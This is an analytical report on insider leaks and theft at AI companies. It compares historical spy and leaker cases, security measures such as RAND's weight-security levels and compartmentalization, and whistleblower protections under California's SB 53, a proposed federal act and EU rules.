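Herbig reports that between 2005 and 2009 the Justice Department received 153 referrals about leaks, opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, none of whom was indicted. Secrecy News' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010), which quotes the FBI's written answer to a senator, gives 183 referrals but the same numbers of investigations and suspects. The FBI's figures amount to about one investigation for every seven referrals, though the FBI opened some investigations on its own initiative. The absence of indictments was partly a matter of timing, because prosecutors indicted Thomas Drake, a suspected leaker at the NSA who was presumably one of the 14, after the FBI had compiled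 its answer.

The FBI said that most referrals lacked enough information to start an investigation, usually because the referring agency had not identified everyone with authorised access to the secret. When it had enough information, the FBI found a suspect about half the time. An AI company that records who opens each file would start with an advantage, unless thousands of employees could read the leaked memo.

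Other figures are just as discouraging for investigators. The FBI opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008, and none reached prosecution, according to the bureau's director, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Justice Department received between 18 and 55 leak referrals a year from 2009 to 2015, according to figures the Federation published. It received many more during President Trump's first term, at least 334 in total, which led to the prosecution of eight people, according to The Daily Beast's summary of a report by The Intercept (2021).

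The referral figures show that people can notice a leak immediately and still not identify its source. Referrals undercount leaks, since officials often leak on purpose and nobody reports those leaks. The figures also don't separate believers from people who enjoyed talking to reporters.

### How investigators found Kim and Sachtleben

According to the Federation of American Scientists, leakers have become easier to trace because contacts between officials and reporters often leave phone and email records. Stephen Kim's case shows how much an employer's own records can reveal. On 11 June 2009, James Rosen of Fox News reported how North Korea planned to respond to a United Nations resolution. That day, the CIA had released a top secret analysis of the subject to 95 people, including Kim.

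Rosen worked from a press office in the State Department building, where Kim also worked. According to Herbig, investigators reconstructed months of contact between the two men by comparing the times each entered and left the building with Kim's desk phone calls, office computer files and emails. They also searched Kim's office late one night. Prosecutors charged Kim in August 2010, about 14 months after the story.

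Donald Sachtleben was harder to find. In May 2012 he visited the FBI laboratory that was examining the bomb from Yemen and phoned a reporter at the Associated Press the same morning. The AP published its story five days later. The FBI interviewed more than 500 people without identifying him.

Investigators then secretly subpoenaed records for more than 20 Associated Press phone lines, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Department of Justice's *Former Federal Contractor Petitions to Plead Guilty* (2013) states that Sachtleben became a suspect only after investigators compared these records with their other evidence. The FBI already had his computer because it had arrested him in an unrelated child pornography case nine days after the leak, but nobody had searched the computer for evidence about the bomb.

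An AI company could repeat much of the Kim investigation, because it owns its badge records, office phones and computers. It couldn't subpoena a news agency's phone records on its own authority, as the government did to find Sachtleben. If the leak was not a crime, the police might not help. Even the government faced strong criticism for obtaining reporters' records in the two cases, and in July 2013 the attorney general issued guidelines that made such records harder to get.

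Some AI leaks therefore remain unexplained. For example, the source of *The Information*'s September 2026 article on the Astra technique is still not publicly known.

### How long did known spies and leakers last?

The table gives the time from a person's first disclosure to arrest, charges or a guilty plea. Some starting dates are approximate.

| | Main motive | Recipient | Published? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
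| Manning | Belief | WikiLeaks | Yes | Under 4 months |
| Leibowitz | Belief | A blogger | Yes | About 8 months |
| Kim | Probably recognition | A reporter | Yes | About 14 months |
| Sachtleben | Probably recognition | A reporter | Yes | About 17 months |
| Kiriakou | Disputed | A reporter | Not the officer's name | At least 3 years |
| Abujihaad | Belief | An Islamist website's publishers | No | About 6 years |
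| Ames | Money | Soviet Union, then Russia | No | 9 years |
| Montes | Belief | Cuba | No | Over 16 years |
| Walker | Money | Soviet Union | No | Nearly 20 years |
| Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers | Belief | Cuba | No | About 30 years |

Hassan Abujihaad's motive was ideological, but his recipient used the material in secret. He was a sailor on an American destroyer and admired violent jihad. Around 2001 he sent the planned route of a Navy battle group to the people behind a website in London. Police found the plan during a raid there, and a former roommate told investigators how Abujihaad had reacted to the arrest of the website's founder. Agents arrested Abujihaad in 2007, and a court convicted him of disclosing classified information.

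The government can discover a leak to a reporter without a published story, as it did in John Kiriakou's case. Kiriakou emailed a covert CIA officer's name to a reporter, who passed it to an investigator working for lawyers of Guantánamo detainees. The government discovered the leak through a classified court filing in January 2009 and charged Kiriakou three years later.

Among the people with secret recipients, believers lasted from about six to 30 years and sellers from nine to nearly 20. These ranges overlap, so the table gives no reason to think that believers are easier to catch when the recipient is the same. The top half of the table has no sellers, because people who want money seldom give their secrets to the public, so the table doesn't show whether sellers would be easier to trace after publication.

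These cases are also famous partly because some of them lasted so long, but most careers in Herbig's full study were shorter. Of the 48 people in the most recent cohort who passed information, 14 did so for less than a year, 22 for between one and five years, and 12 for five years or more. Those 12 are a quarter of the group, compared with about 40% in each of the earlier cohorts.

Some of the decline in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, may be an illusion. The study ended in 2015, so nobody who started in 2012 could have a five-year career in the data. A spy who began in 2000 and remained undetected would not be in the data. It will take many years to find out whether recent spies get caught sooner.

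### Is it the motive or the number of meetings?

An insider who keeps delivering secrets gives investigators more chances to detect the leak. Suppose each delivery carried a 2% chance of exposure, although real risks would vary. Someone who made one delivery would probably escape, but someone who made 50 would have a 64% chance of getting caught. Ideological insiders, like mercenary ones, may make repeated deliveries, as the Myerses did to Cuba.

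Paid insiders leave financial traces that unpaid believers do not. Ames received millions of dollars, while Montes and the Myerses had no salary from Cuba to hide. Being unpaid helps a believer avoid detection, but Montes was still caught eventually, and Ames was not caught quickly despite the money.

Someone other than the employer often helps expose an insider who supplies secrets covertly. Wilder quotes John Walker as blaming his arrest on running out of money to keep his former wife quiet, after which she phoned the FBI. The Soviet Union gave the CIA a reason to look for a spy by arresting the agents Ames had named. A company might similarly learn of a theft if a rival suddenly released a product that used the company's unpublished method.

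A state that used stolen model weights in secret would give the company no such warning. The company might also have few chances to catch the insider. Ames had to keep going back to his handlers because the CIA kept producing new secrets, but an engineer who hands over a working model may never need to meet the buyer again.

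## Which security measures work against which motive?

Limits on who can access a secret, or on how much anyone can copy, work against both ideological and mercenary insiders. Pay, company shares and legal threats change what a person would gain or lose by leaking, so they should deter mercenary insiders most. Vetting usually checks for debt and foreign ties, so it may miss ideological insiders who have neither.

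The table sorts the main measures by how they work. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | How it works | Mercenary insider | Ideological insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pay, and shares that arrive over several years | Gives the person more to lose | Useful until the person sells the shares | Weak against strong convictions |
| Limits on joining a rival | Removes the reward | Useful if the person wants a new job | Little effect |
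| Checks for debt and second jobs | Finds people who need money or have a buyer | Sometimes useful | Little effect |
| Threat of prosecution | Raises the cost of getting caught | Depends on whether the person expects to get caught | The same, except for the few who would accept prison |
| Fewer people with access | Leaves fewer possible leakers | Useful | Useful |
| Approval by two people | Forces the insider to find an accomplice | Useful | Useful, unless colleagues share the belief |
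| Limits on how much data can leave | Blocks large files | Protects weights, but not ideas | Protects weights, but not a short report |

Limits on joining rivals are hard to impose in California, which doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements.

Security measures that don't target a particular motive can still affect some insiders more than others, because insiders take different things. A limit on outgoing data would stop someone from taking a model, whether to publish it or to sell it, but would do almost nothing to stop a worried researcher from giving a journalist two pages of test results.

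Requiring approval by two people is also somewhat less effective against ideological insiders than mercenary ones, because people with the same convictions often join the same team. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would help to steal a model (an invented figure). If these employees were spread randomly, both members would be willing in about one pair in a million. In a team where one person in ten would help, it would be about one pair in a hundred. Mercenary insiders can find accomplices too, as the "ambitious leaders" in the CERT research did, but they have to share the profits.

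### What RAND's security levels do about insiders

RAND's 2024 study of model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system could probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops most ordinary operations by the leading state agencies, and SL5 might stop even the few operations those agencies care about most.

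RAND does not define its security levels by the attacker's motive. A company at SL2 has no particular protection against its own staff, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, RAND treats a resentful employee and a criminal gang as equally hard to stop, because the gang has more money and skill but the employee starts with access.

The main idea at SL3 is that people can use the weights for their work without being able to read them. RAND suggests three ways to do this:

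- Researchers send requests through software that returns only the model's answers or other limited results.
- Researchers run any program they like on the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave the system.
- Researchers work freely with the weights in a closed room, on computers with no outside connections.

In one example, each approved researcher can take out one gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take one person more than 80 years but fifty people less than two, so the study also proposes a fixed limit on the number of accounts. It recommends a wide safety margin as well, since part of a model might be useful to a thief.

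SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own programs on the weights with limited output, 50 to work in the closed room and 20 to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Permissions expire unless someone renews them.

Some experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, but others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

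More recent expert opinion also favours measures that don't depend on the insider's motive. In the ranking that Gekker and colleagues collected, hardware that protects weights and code while they are in use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. Vetting people for access to sensitive AI was on the agenda but didn't make the top ten.

### Secrets that people carry in their heads

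A limit of one gigabyte a month doesn't stop someone from leaking a training method they remember. In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the five levels to algorithmic secrets, drawing on a workshop and interviews with specialists in security and AI. They conclude that companies can't keep these secrets in one guarded place, as they can with weights, because the same method may exist in code, documents, messages and several people's memories.

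The main proposal is to divide the secrets into compartments, so that few people know all of them. In an invented example, Dr. Chen chooses a company's training data and needs to know how a cheaper training method depends on that data. At the first level, there are no compartments, and a colleague posts the entire method in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second, the team that owns the method sends her only a summary of what she needs. At the third, each compartment has a code name, and software records the transfer and alerts security staff because it is the first between the two teams. At the fourth, two people must approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify her copy if it leaked. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the method.

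Dr. Chen can't leak a secret she never learns, whether her motive is a better job or a public debate. But the people who developed the method know it, and no compartment can exclude them. Dana would be one of them if she had worked on the method in the report she copied. The company would then have to rely more on her loyalty, her contract and her fear of prosecution than if she only ran a finished model, so her motive would matter more.

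A company can cancel a former employee's accounts, but she still remembers what she learned there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may share secrets for ideological reasons, to advance their careers or by accident, and may not realise that what they know belongs to their old employer. They recommend a formal exit process that recovers devices and reminds people of their obligations. This would help most with honest people who don't know where the line is. It would probably have helped less with Linwei Ding, who had already thought about the difference between Google's documents and his own knowledge.

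The higher levels intrude on people's private lives. The fourth includes restrictions on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships that might expose someone to pressure, and reviews of what staff publish. The fifth may require people to live on site. These conditions would make it much harder for a stranger to recruit Dana, but they probably wouldn't improve the opinion of someone who already disapproved of the company.

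### Would a longer sentence stop a believer?

A longer prison sentence can deter a believer more than a seller, even though the seller is weighing risk against profit and the believer may be ready to suffer, because the risk of getting caught depends on who receives the leak. In the invented figures for Dana's file, doubling the cost of getting caught to $10 million would still leave a secret sale to one competitor worth $2 million to her. The same change would turn publication from a gain into a loss, because publication is much more likely to get her caught. A heavier penalty would therefore not stop Dana from selling the file, but it would stop her from publishing it for her beliefs unless she hardly cared about prison.

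Most ideological insiders seem willing to risk prison for their beliefs but still try to avoid it. Matthew Diaz mailed his list of Guantánamo detainees anonymously, and Edward Snowden left for Hong Kong before the first story about his leaks appeared. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers hid their work for Cuba for thirty years.

Long prison sentences don't deter every seller. Aldrich Ames knew how spies were punished, and Ding copied Google's files despite trade secret laws. Someone who feels too clever to get caught, as many spies did, will hardly fear 20 years in prison more than ten. Research on ordinary crime also generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

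All these people acted despite the law, so their cases can't show how many others it deterred. Trends in leaking don't show whether the law deters people either. American prosecutors began to charge leakers more often after 2009, but agencies reported far more leaks a year during President Trump's first term than between 2009 and 2015. Leaks may have become more common despite the prosecutions, or agencies may have reported a larger share of them.

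RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors access to the weights and will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. It says having employees sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance. That is plausible for someone who is wavering, but Ding had already made up his mind, and signing a statement for Google didn't stop him.

Shares in the company have a mixed record as a deterrent. The prospect of shares didn't keep Leopold Aschenbrenner or Jacob Coxon quiet, though both gave up money to speak freely, not to steal documents. Shares also stop deterring employees who can sell them. xAI says Xuechen Li sold shares just before he quit.

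### Can vetting find a future leaker?

At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds a programme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons. At the top security level for algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict some secrets to people with a security clearance from a single country.

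Background checks look for debts, crimes, foreign connections and false claims about past jobs. They could catch a seller in financial trouble, but not a well-paid, ambitious engineer who wants to run a company. Screening for foreign ties would burden many innocent researchers and still miss an ideological leaker who had none. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all leaked classified material after being vetted for top secret clearances.

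Trained agents of a foreign state are also likely to pass vetting. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn that even excellent vetting can't remove this risk.

A company that wanted to find ideological insiders would have to ask people about their beliefs. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, so rejecting people who campaign for stricter AI laws, for example, could be illegal. A company that excluded people who think AI could cause a catastrophe would also lose much of its safety staff, because they are the people most likely to want to work on preventing one. Screening out supporters of open models would remove fewer safety staff but raise the same legal question.

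Beliefs also change after hiring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that he had begun to worry about the company's changing culture before the board briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023. The removal of three board members who focused on safety then confirmed his fears. An interview at hiring could not have revealed how he would react to these later events.

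Repeated screening can find a new debt or an undeclared job. It is less suited to detecting a change of conviction, especially one caused by the company's own decisions, because an employee who has lost faith in the company has little reason to tell its security staff. Screening might still deter leaks by people it can't identify. According to RAND, it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but some kinds have been shown to deter it.

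### Which insiders do AI companies leave out?

Anthropic has been unusually specific about the insiders it can't stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* ties its security to how dangerous its models could be, and the relevant standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Until 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, meaning very capable employees under a foreign state's control or influence. That day, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

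Anthropic called it a minor revision to exclude "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The change came in the same month that *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under the standard. Critics objected that "sophisticated" included employees with access to systems that process the weights, and that nobody outside the company knew how many such employees there were. If they are right, the standard does not cover some of the people best placed to steal a model.

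Like RAND's levels, the exclusion depends on what insiders can do and who supports them, not on what they want. An employee who thinks every model should be public could be in scope in one job and out of scope after moving to another. An insider controlled by a foreign state is out of scope whether the state uses money, shared beliefs or threats.

The position had not changed by February 2026, when Anthropic said in a risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues that stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In an explanation of its new policy, Anthropic said it had hoped governments would help with safeguards that are difficult for one company to achieve, and that its plans had only partly worked out. The latest version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has a section on risk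 reports, including review by outsiders, and puts its notes on the safety levels in an appendix.

OpenAI's framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". That aim is broader than Anthropic's, but stating it isn't evidence that the safeguards work. The passage they cite from Google DeepMind's framework concerns models that might undermine human control, not employees.

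California's SB 53 and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but set no minimum standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many people can use, alter or copy their internal models, and how many can use versions without the usual safety filters. They suggest sending these figures to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could learn from the details. For the same reason, a company that publishes little about its defences may still have good ones.

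In 2025 OpenAI dismissed members of its insider-risk team, which protects material such as model weights, according to a report by The Information that Zafar summarises in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said the team had to adapt to a wider range of threats as the company grew.

The explanation could be true, since a company may replace specialists when its needs change. The summary doesn't include the number of people dismissed or the size of the team afterwards, which would be much better evidence of whether protection got weaker. RAND suggests that at SL3 a company's security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of its staff, whichever is larger, so a company with 5,000 employees would need 250.

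OpenAI could still investigate its own people in 2026, when it dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling information and its staff found a recorder in a conference room. The recorder also shows a limit of protecting files, since rules about who can open a document don't stop someone from recording a conversation about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend soundproof rooms for the most sensitive discussions, but only at their fourth security level.

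### What restricted access costs

Security makes decisions at Dr. Chen's company slower and probably worse. At the higher levels she receives someone else's summary, and she may not know enough about the method to notice what is missing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that their top level, where nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, is particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Their experts mostly agreed that strong protection would help and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it.

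These rules would hinder interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, more than most safety research. RAND notes that popular software for this work needs full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids outside a closed room. A company that applied the rules strictly could therefore restrict this research more than it restricts sales of the model.

Internal safety review has a similar problem, because people can't object to something they don't know about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each employee who reads about a new training method independently has a 5% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw and a 0.1% chance of leaking the method.

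| Readers | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

Restricting the method to ten people prevents most leaks but makes it likely that nobody will notice the flaw. The choice depends on whether a leak or an unnoticed flaw would be worse. A company might reasonably accept a 10% chance of losing a method that competitors will discover in six months anyway, but not a 10% chance of losing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

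Secrecy rules can also protect a company from criticism. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If Kokotajlo was right, a publication review meant to stop leaks could easily become a way to suppress embarrassing research, and employees who noticed this would have one more reason to leak.

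As a compromise, a company could give a small group of safety reviewers access to every compartment. They could read what they needed on systems that let very little data out, and two of them could examine each project. But these reviewers would know more of the company's secrets than almost anyone else. Many would also have taken the job because they worry about AI, so a test for dissent would flag them first.

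Dana's report shows how hard it can be to separate secrets. The company could have put the training method in one file and the failed safety tests in another, so that someone who leaked the tests wouldn't also give away the method. But a reviewer trying to find out why the model gave dangerous advice about pathogens might need to know how the company trained it.

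## Do lawful ways to raise concerns reduce leaks?

Lawful ways to raise concerns probably prevent some leaks by people who are worried about safety, though there is no good measure of how many. They do very little to stop insiders who want money, and nothing to stop someone who wants to publish a model's weights on principle.

The argument for lawful channels is that some insiders leak because they see no other way to be heard. If they trusted an official way to report problems without losing their jobs, some would use it instead of calling a journalist. Matthew Diaz fits this description fairly well, since he mailed the detainees' names after the Pentagon had refused to release them. Edward Snowden may not, because there is little evidence for his claim that he raised his concerns internally. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers do not, because they had no complaint that an American official could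 have settled.

Known cases suggest that some leakers wanted someone to hear their concerns, and company records show that employees use hotlines. It is much less certain that people who use such channels would otherwise have leaked.

In the invented figures for Dana's file, publishing the failed safety tests was worth $2 million to her as a believer. Suppose her company opens a hotline, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will punish her for using it, at the same cost of $5 million. The hotline is then better for her than publishing only if she thinks it has more than an 11% chance of getting the dangerous model withdrawn. If she puts the risk of punishment at 30%, that chance must be above 17.5%. If she only wants money, a secret sale to one competitor is still worth $2.5 million to her, however well the hotline works.

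Dana could also try the hotline first and publish if it failed, but then her managers would know whom to suspect. If that raised her chance of getting caught from 60% to 90%, publication would be worth only $0.5 million. A cautious person might therefore go straight to a reporter unless the hotline was really anonymous.

A channel for raising concerns also needs someone to act on them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times*, so the warning eventually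 reached the press, though it isn't known who passed it on.

### Two million reports to company hotlines

The best data come from ordinary companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such hotlines, supplied the data, which excluded names and the text of the complaints. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each firm used its hotline by the number of reports, the amount of detail in them and how often managers reviewed the reports.

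Firms with more internal reports later had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less for both. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. When two firms' hotline use differed by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between firms, the more active firm had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the following three years.

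Companies that used their hotlines more faced fewer lawsuits, which counts against the suspicion that a busy hotline is a sign of a troubled company. This doesn't show that the hotlines prevented lawsuits, because good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also more profitable, and among the larger firms, the badly governed ones used theirs less.

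Reports to regulators are the nearest thing to a leak in the study, since fines and lawsuits are not leaks. If hotlines kept complaints inside the company, firms with busy hotlines should have had fewer of these reports, but Stubben and Welch found no association. FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, based on an interview with Welch, lists fewer reports to regulators among the findings, but Stubben and Welch's own post is the better source. Perhaps the hotlines kept some complaints inside while encouraging other people to take theirs further, or perhaps the people who use hotlines and the people who go to regulators hardly overlap.

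Most of the reports also had little in common with a warning about AI. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% business integrity and 8% workplace safety. A manager can investigate a bullying complaint and discipline the person responsible. It would cost the company far more to act on an engineer's concern that its main product could help someone build a weapon.

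### Did official channels stop government leaks?

A 1998 act gave American intelligence staff a legal way to raise concerns with Congress, and the House Intelligence Committee cited it against Snowden. Leak referrals to the Justice Department later rose, but the act was in force throughout that rise, so the act can't explain it.

The 1998 act might still have prevented some leaks, since no one can know how many there would have been without it. A fair test would need some agencies to improve their channels while similar ones did not, and even that would miss leaks that nobody noticed. The act would also be a poor example of a trusted channel, because it did not explicitly forbid reprisals.

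### What can an AI employee lawfully report?

California's SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the law's text on FindLaw, they can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to a superior, a colleague with the authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. A company may not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent these reports.

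The law's definition of catastrophic risk, as published on FindLaw, is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it would have to involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

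Suppose Ruth, who ran the pathogen tests in the second half of Dana's report, tells the attorney general that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, so SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe what she says. It would not protect her if the model only repeated advice that anyone could find elsewhere, because the law's definition excludes that.

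SB 53 gives Ruth no explicit protection if she sends the same results to a newspaper. LawAI points out that this is true even when the danger is imminent. An outside safety group does not count as a protected recipient either, and a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority."

Dana is less protected than Ruth because she works on training. If she isn't a covered employee, she could report to a government agency under California's general whistleblower law only if she believed the company had broken a law, for example by leaving the tests out of an assessment it had to send to the state. Contractors have neither protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

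If the company dismisses Ruth, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. But the state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a tiny amount for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

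Employees who use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires must receive monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors must see the reports and responses every quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. However, LawAI notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from finding out who filed a report, so someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could be identified and have no protection from retaliation.

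In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch think the protections are inadequate as written but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. Much depends on who counts as a covered employee. A court could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

### The federal bill and the European rules

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill would cover former employees and independent contractors, and that whistleblowers must act in good faith but need not prove that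 anybody broke the law. The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for a lawful report.

The bill has not become law. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, saw a better chance in an amendment that Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered in June to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The amendment may still be left out of the final text. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their own versions of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.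 A third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also includes whistleblower protections.

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but think they help too late. A court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but the agreement can still frighten someone still deciding whether to speak. They cite a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Financial regulators already treat imposing such an agreement as an offence in itself, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, and explicit protection for shares that a company might take back. AIWI, the AI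 Whistleblower Initiative that Koch founded, would also extend the bill to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement, including unpaid outside testers.

A 2019 European Union directive requires organisations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. The directive is broader than California's law because it protects some disclosures to the public. A person can go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is good reason to believe the danger is imminent. The directive also covers contractors, and relatives who might suffer for a report. Covering relatives would matter in San Francisco, where, LawAI notes, both members of a couple often work in AI, but the directive probably doesn't protect staff employed there.

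| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees, but mainly risk staff if no law was broken | Current and former employees, contractors | Employees, contractors and others who work with the organisation |
| Subject | Breaches of law, catastrophic risks | Breaches of law, security flaws, substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |
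| Status | In force | Not passed | In force |

### The right to warn

A 2024 dispute over company shares strongly influenced the debate about these laws. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put shares worth nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI gave way after press coverage.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body,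 and to support open criticism. Their most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought whistleblower protection was sensible in principle but objected to that last request. He argued that disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies can be dangerous however good the intentions, and that the policy would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit. Chelsea Manning's case supports his argument, because she wrongly thought the war reports no longer identified any sources. Ruth could make the same kind of mistake with her pathogen tests. Teams might also tell safety staff less if they knew the staff could publish their secrets.

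But the letter's signatories accepted some limits on disclosure. They agreed that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should first go through a proper anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the option of going public. A supporter could add that someone has to decide whether a disclosure is too dangerous, and that a company with a product to sell isn't a neutral judge.

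Much of the disagreement disappears if the recipient is an official who can keep a secret. Ruth can give the attorney general her test results without exposing them to anyone who might misuse them. The American laws and bills largely rely on such officials, but they don't settle what happens if the official does nothing. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law and sees no response is in much the same position as the signatories were in 2024.

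### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could remove one reason to leak, since insiders have less need to smuggle out test results that independent people can already read. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed safety auditors. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit METR's access or end the partnership.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

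OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. So its work with METR continued. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if the company releases the model in the meantime. Redactions are harder to judge, because a company has good reason to remove a training method from a public report, and readers can't tell whether it has also removed something embarrassing. An employee who can compare the public report with the original might leak what was removed.

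The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while the evaluators depend on the companies' consent. Koch's (2026) *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* makes a similar complaint about an accord that OpenAI's president signed shortly before the dismissals. The signatories promised to work with an outside auditor, but President Trump called the promise "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce it. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that California could have gone further, but the final version of SB 53 dropped a provision on third-party audits.

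SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to evaluators, so if Ruth tells someone from METR about her tests, she relies on her employer's permission. Korbak says he had this permission and lost his job anyway, while OpenAI says the three broke its policies. The law does not protect evaluators from retaliation either, so a company could end its arrangement with them after an unwelcome report.

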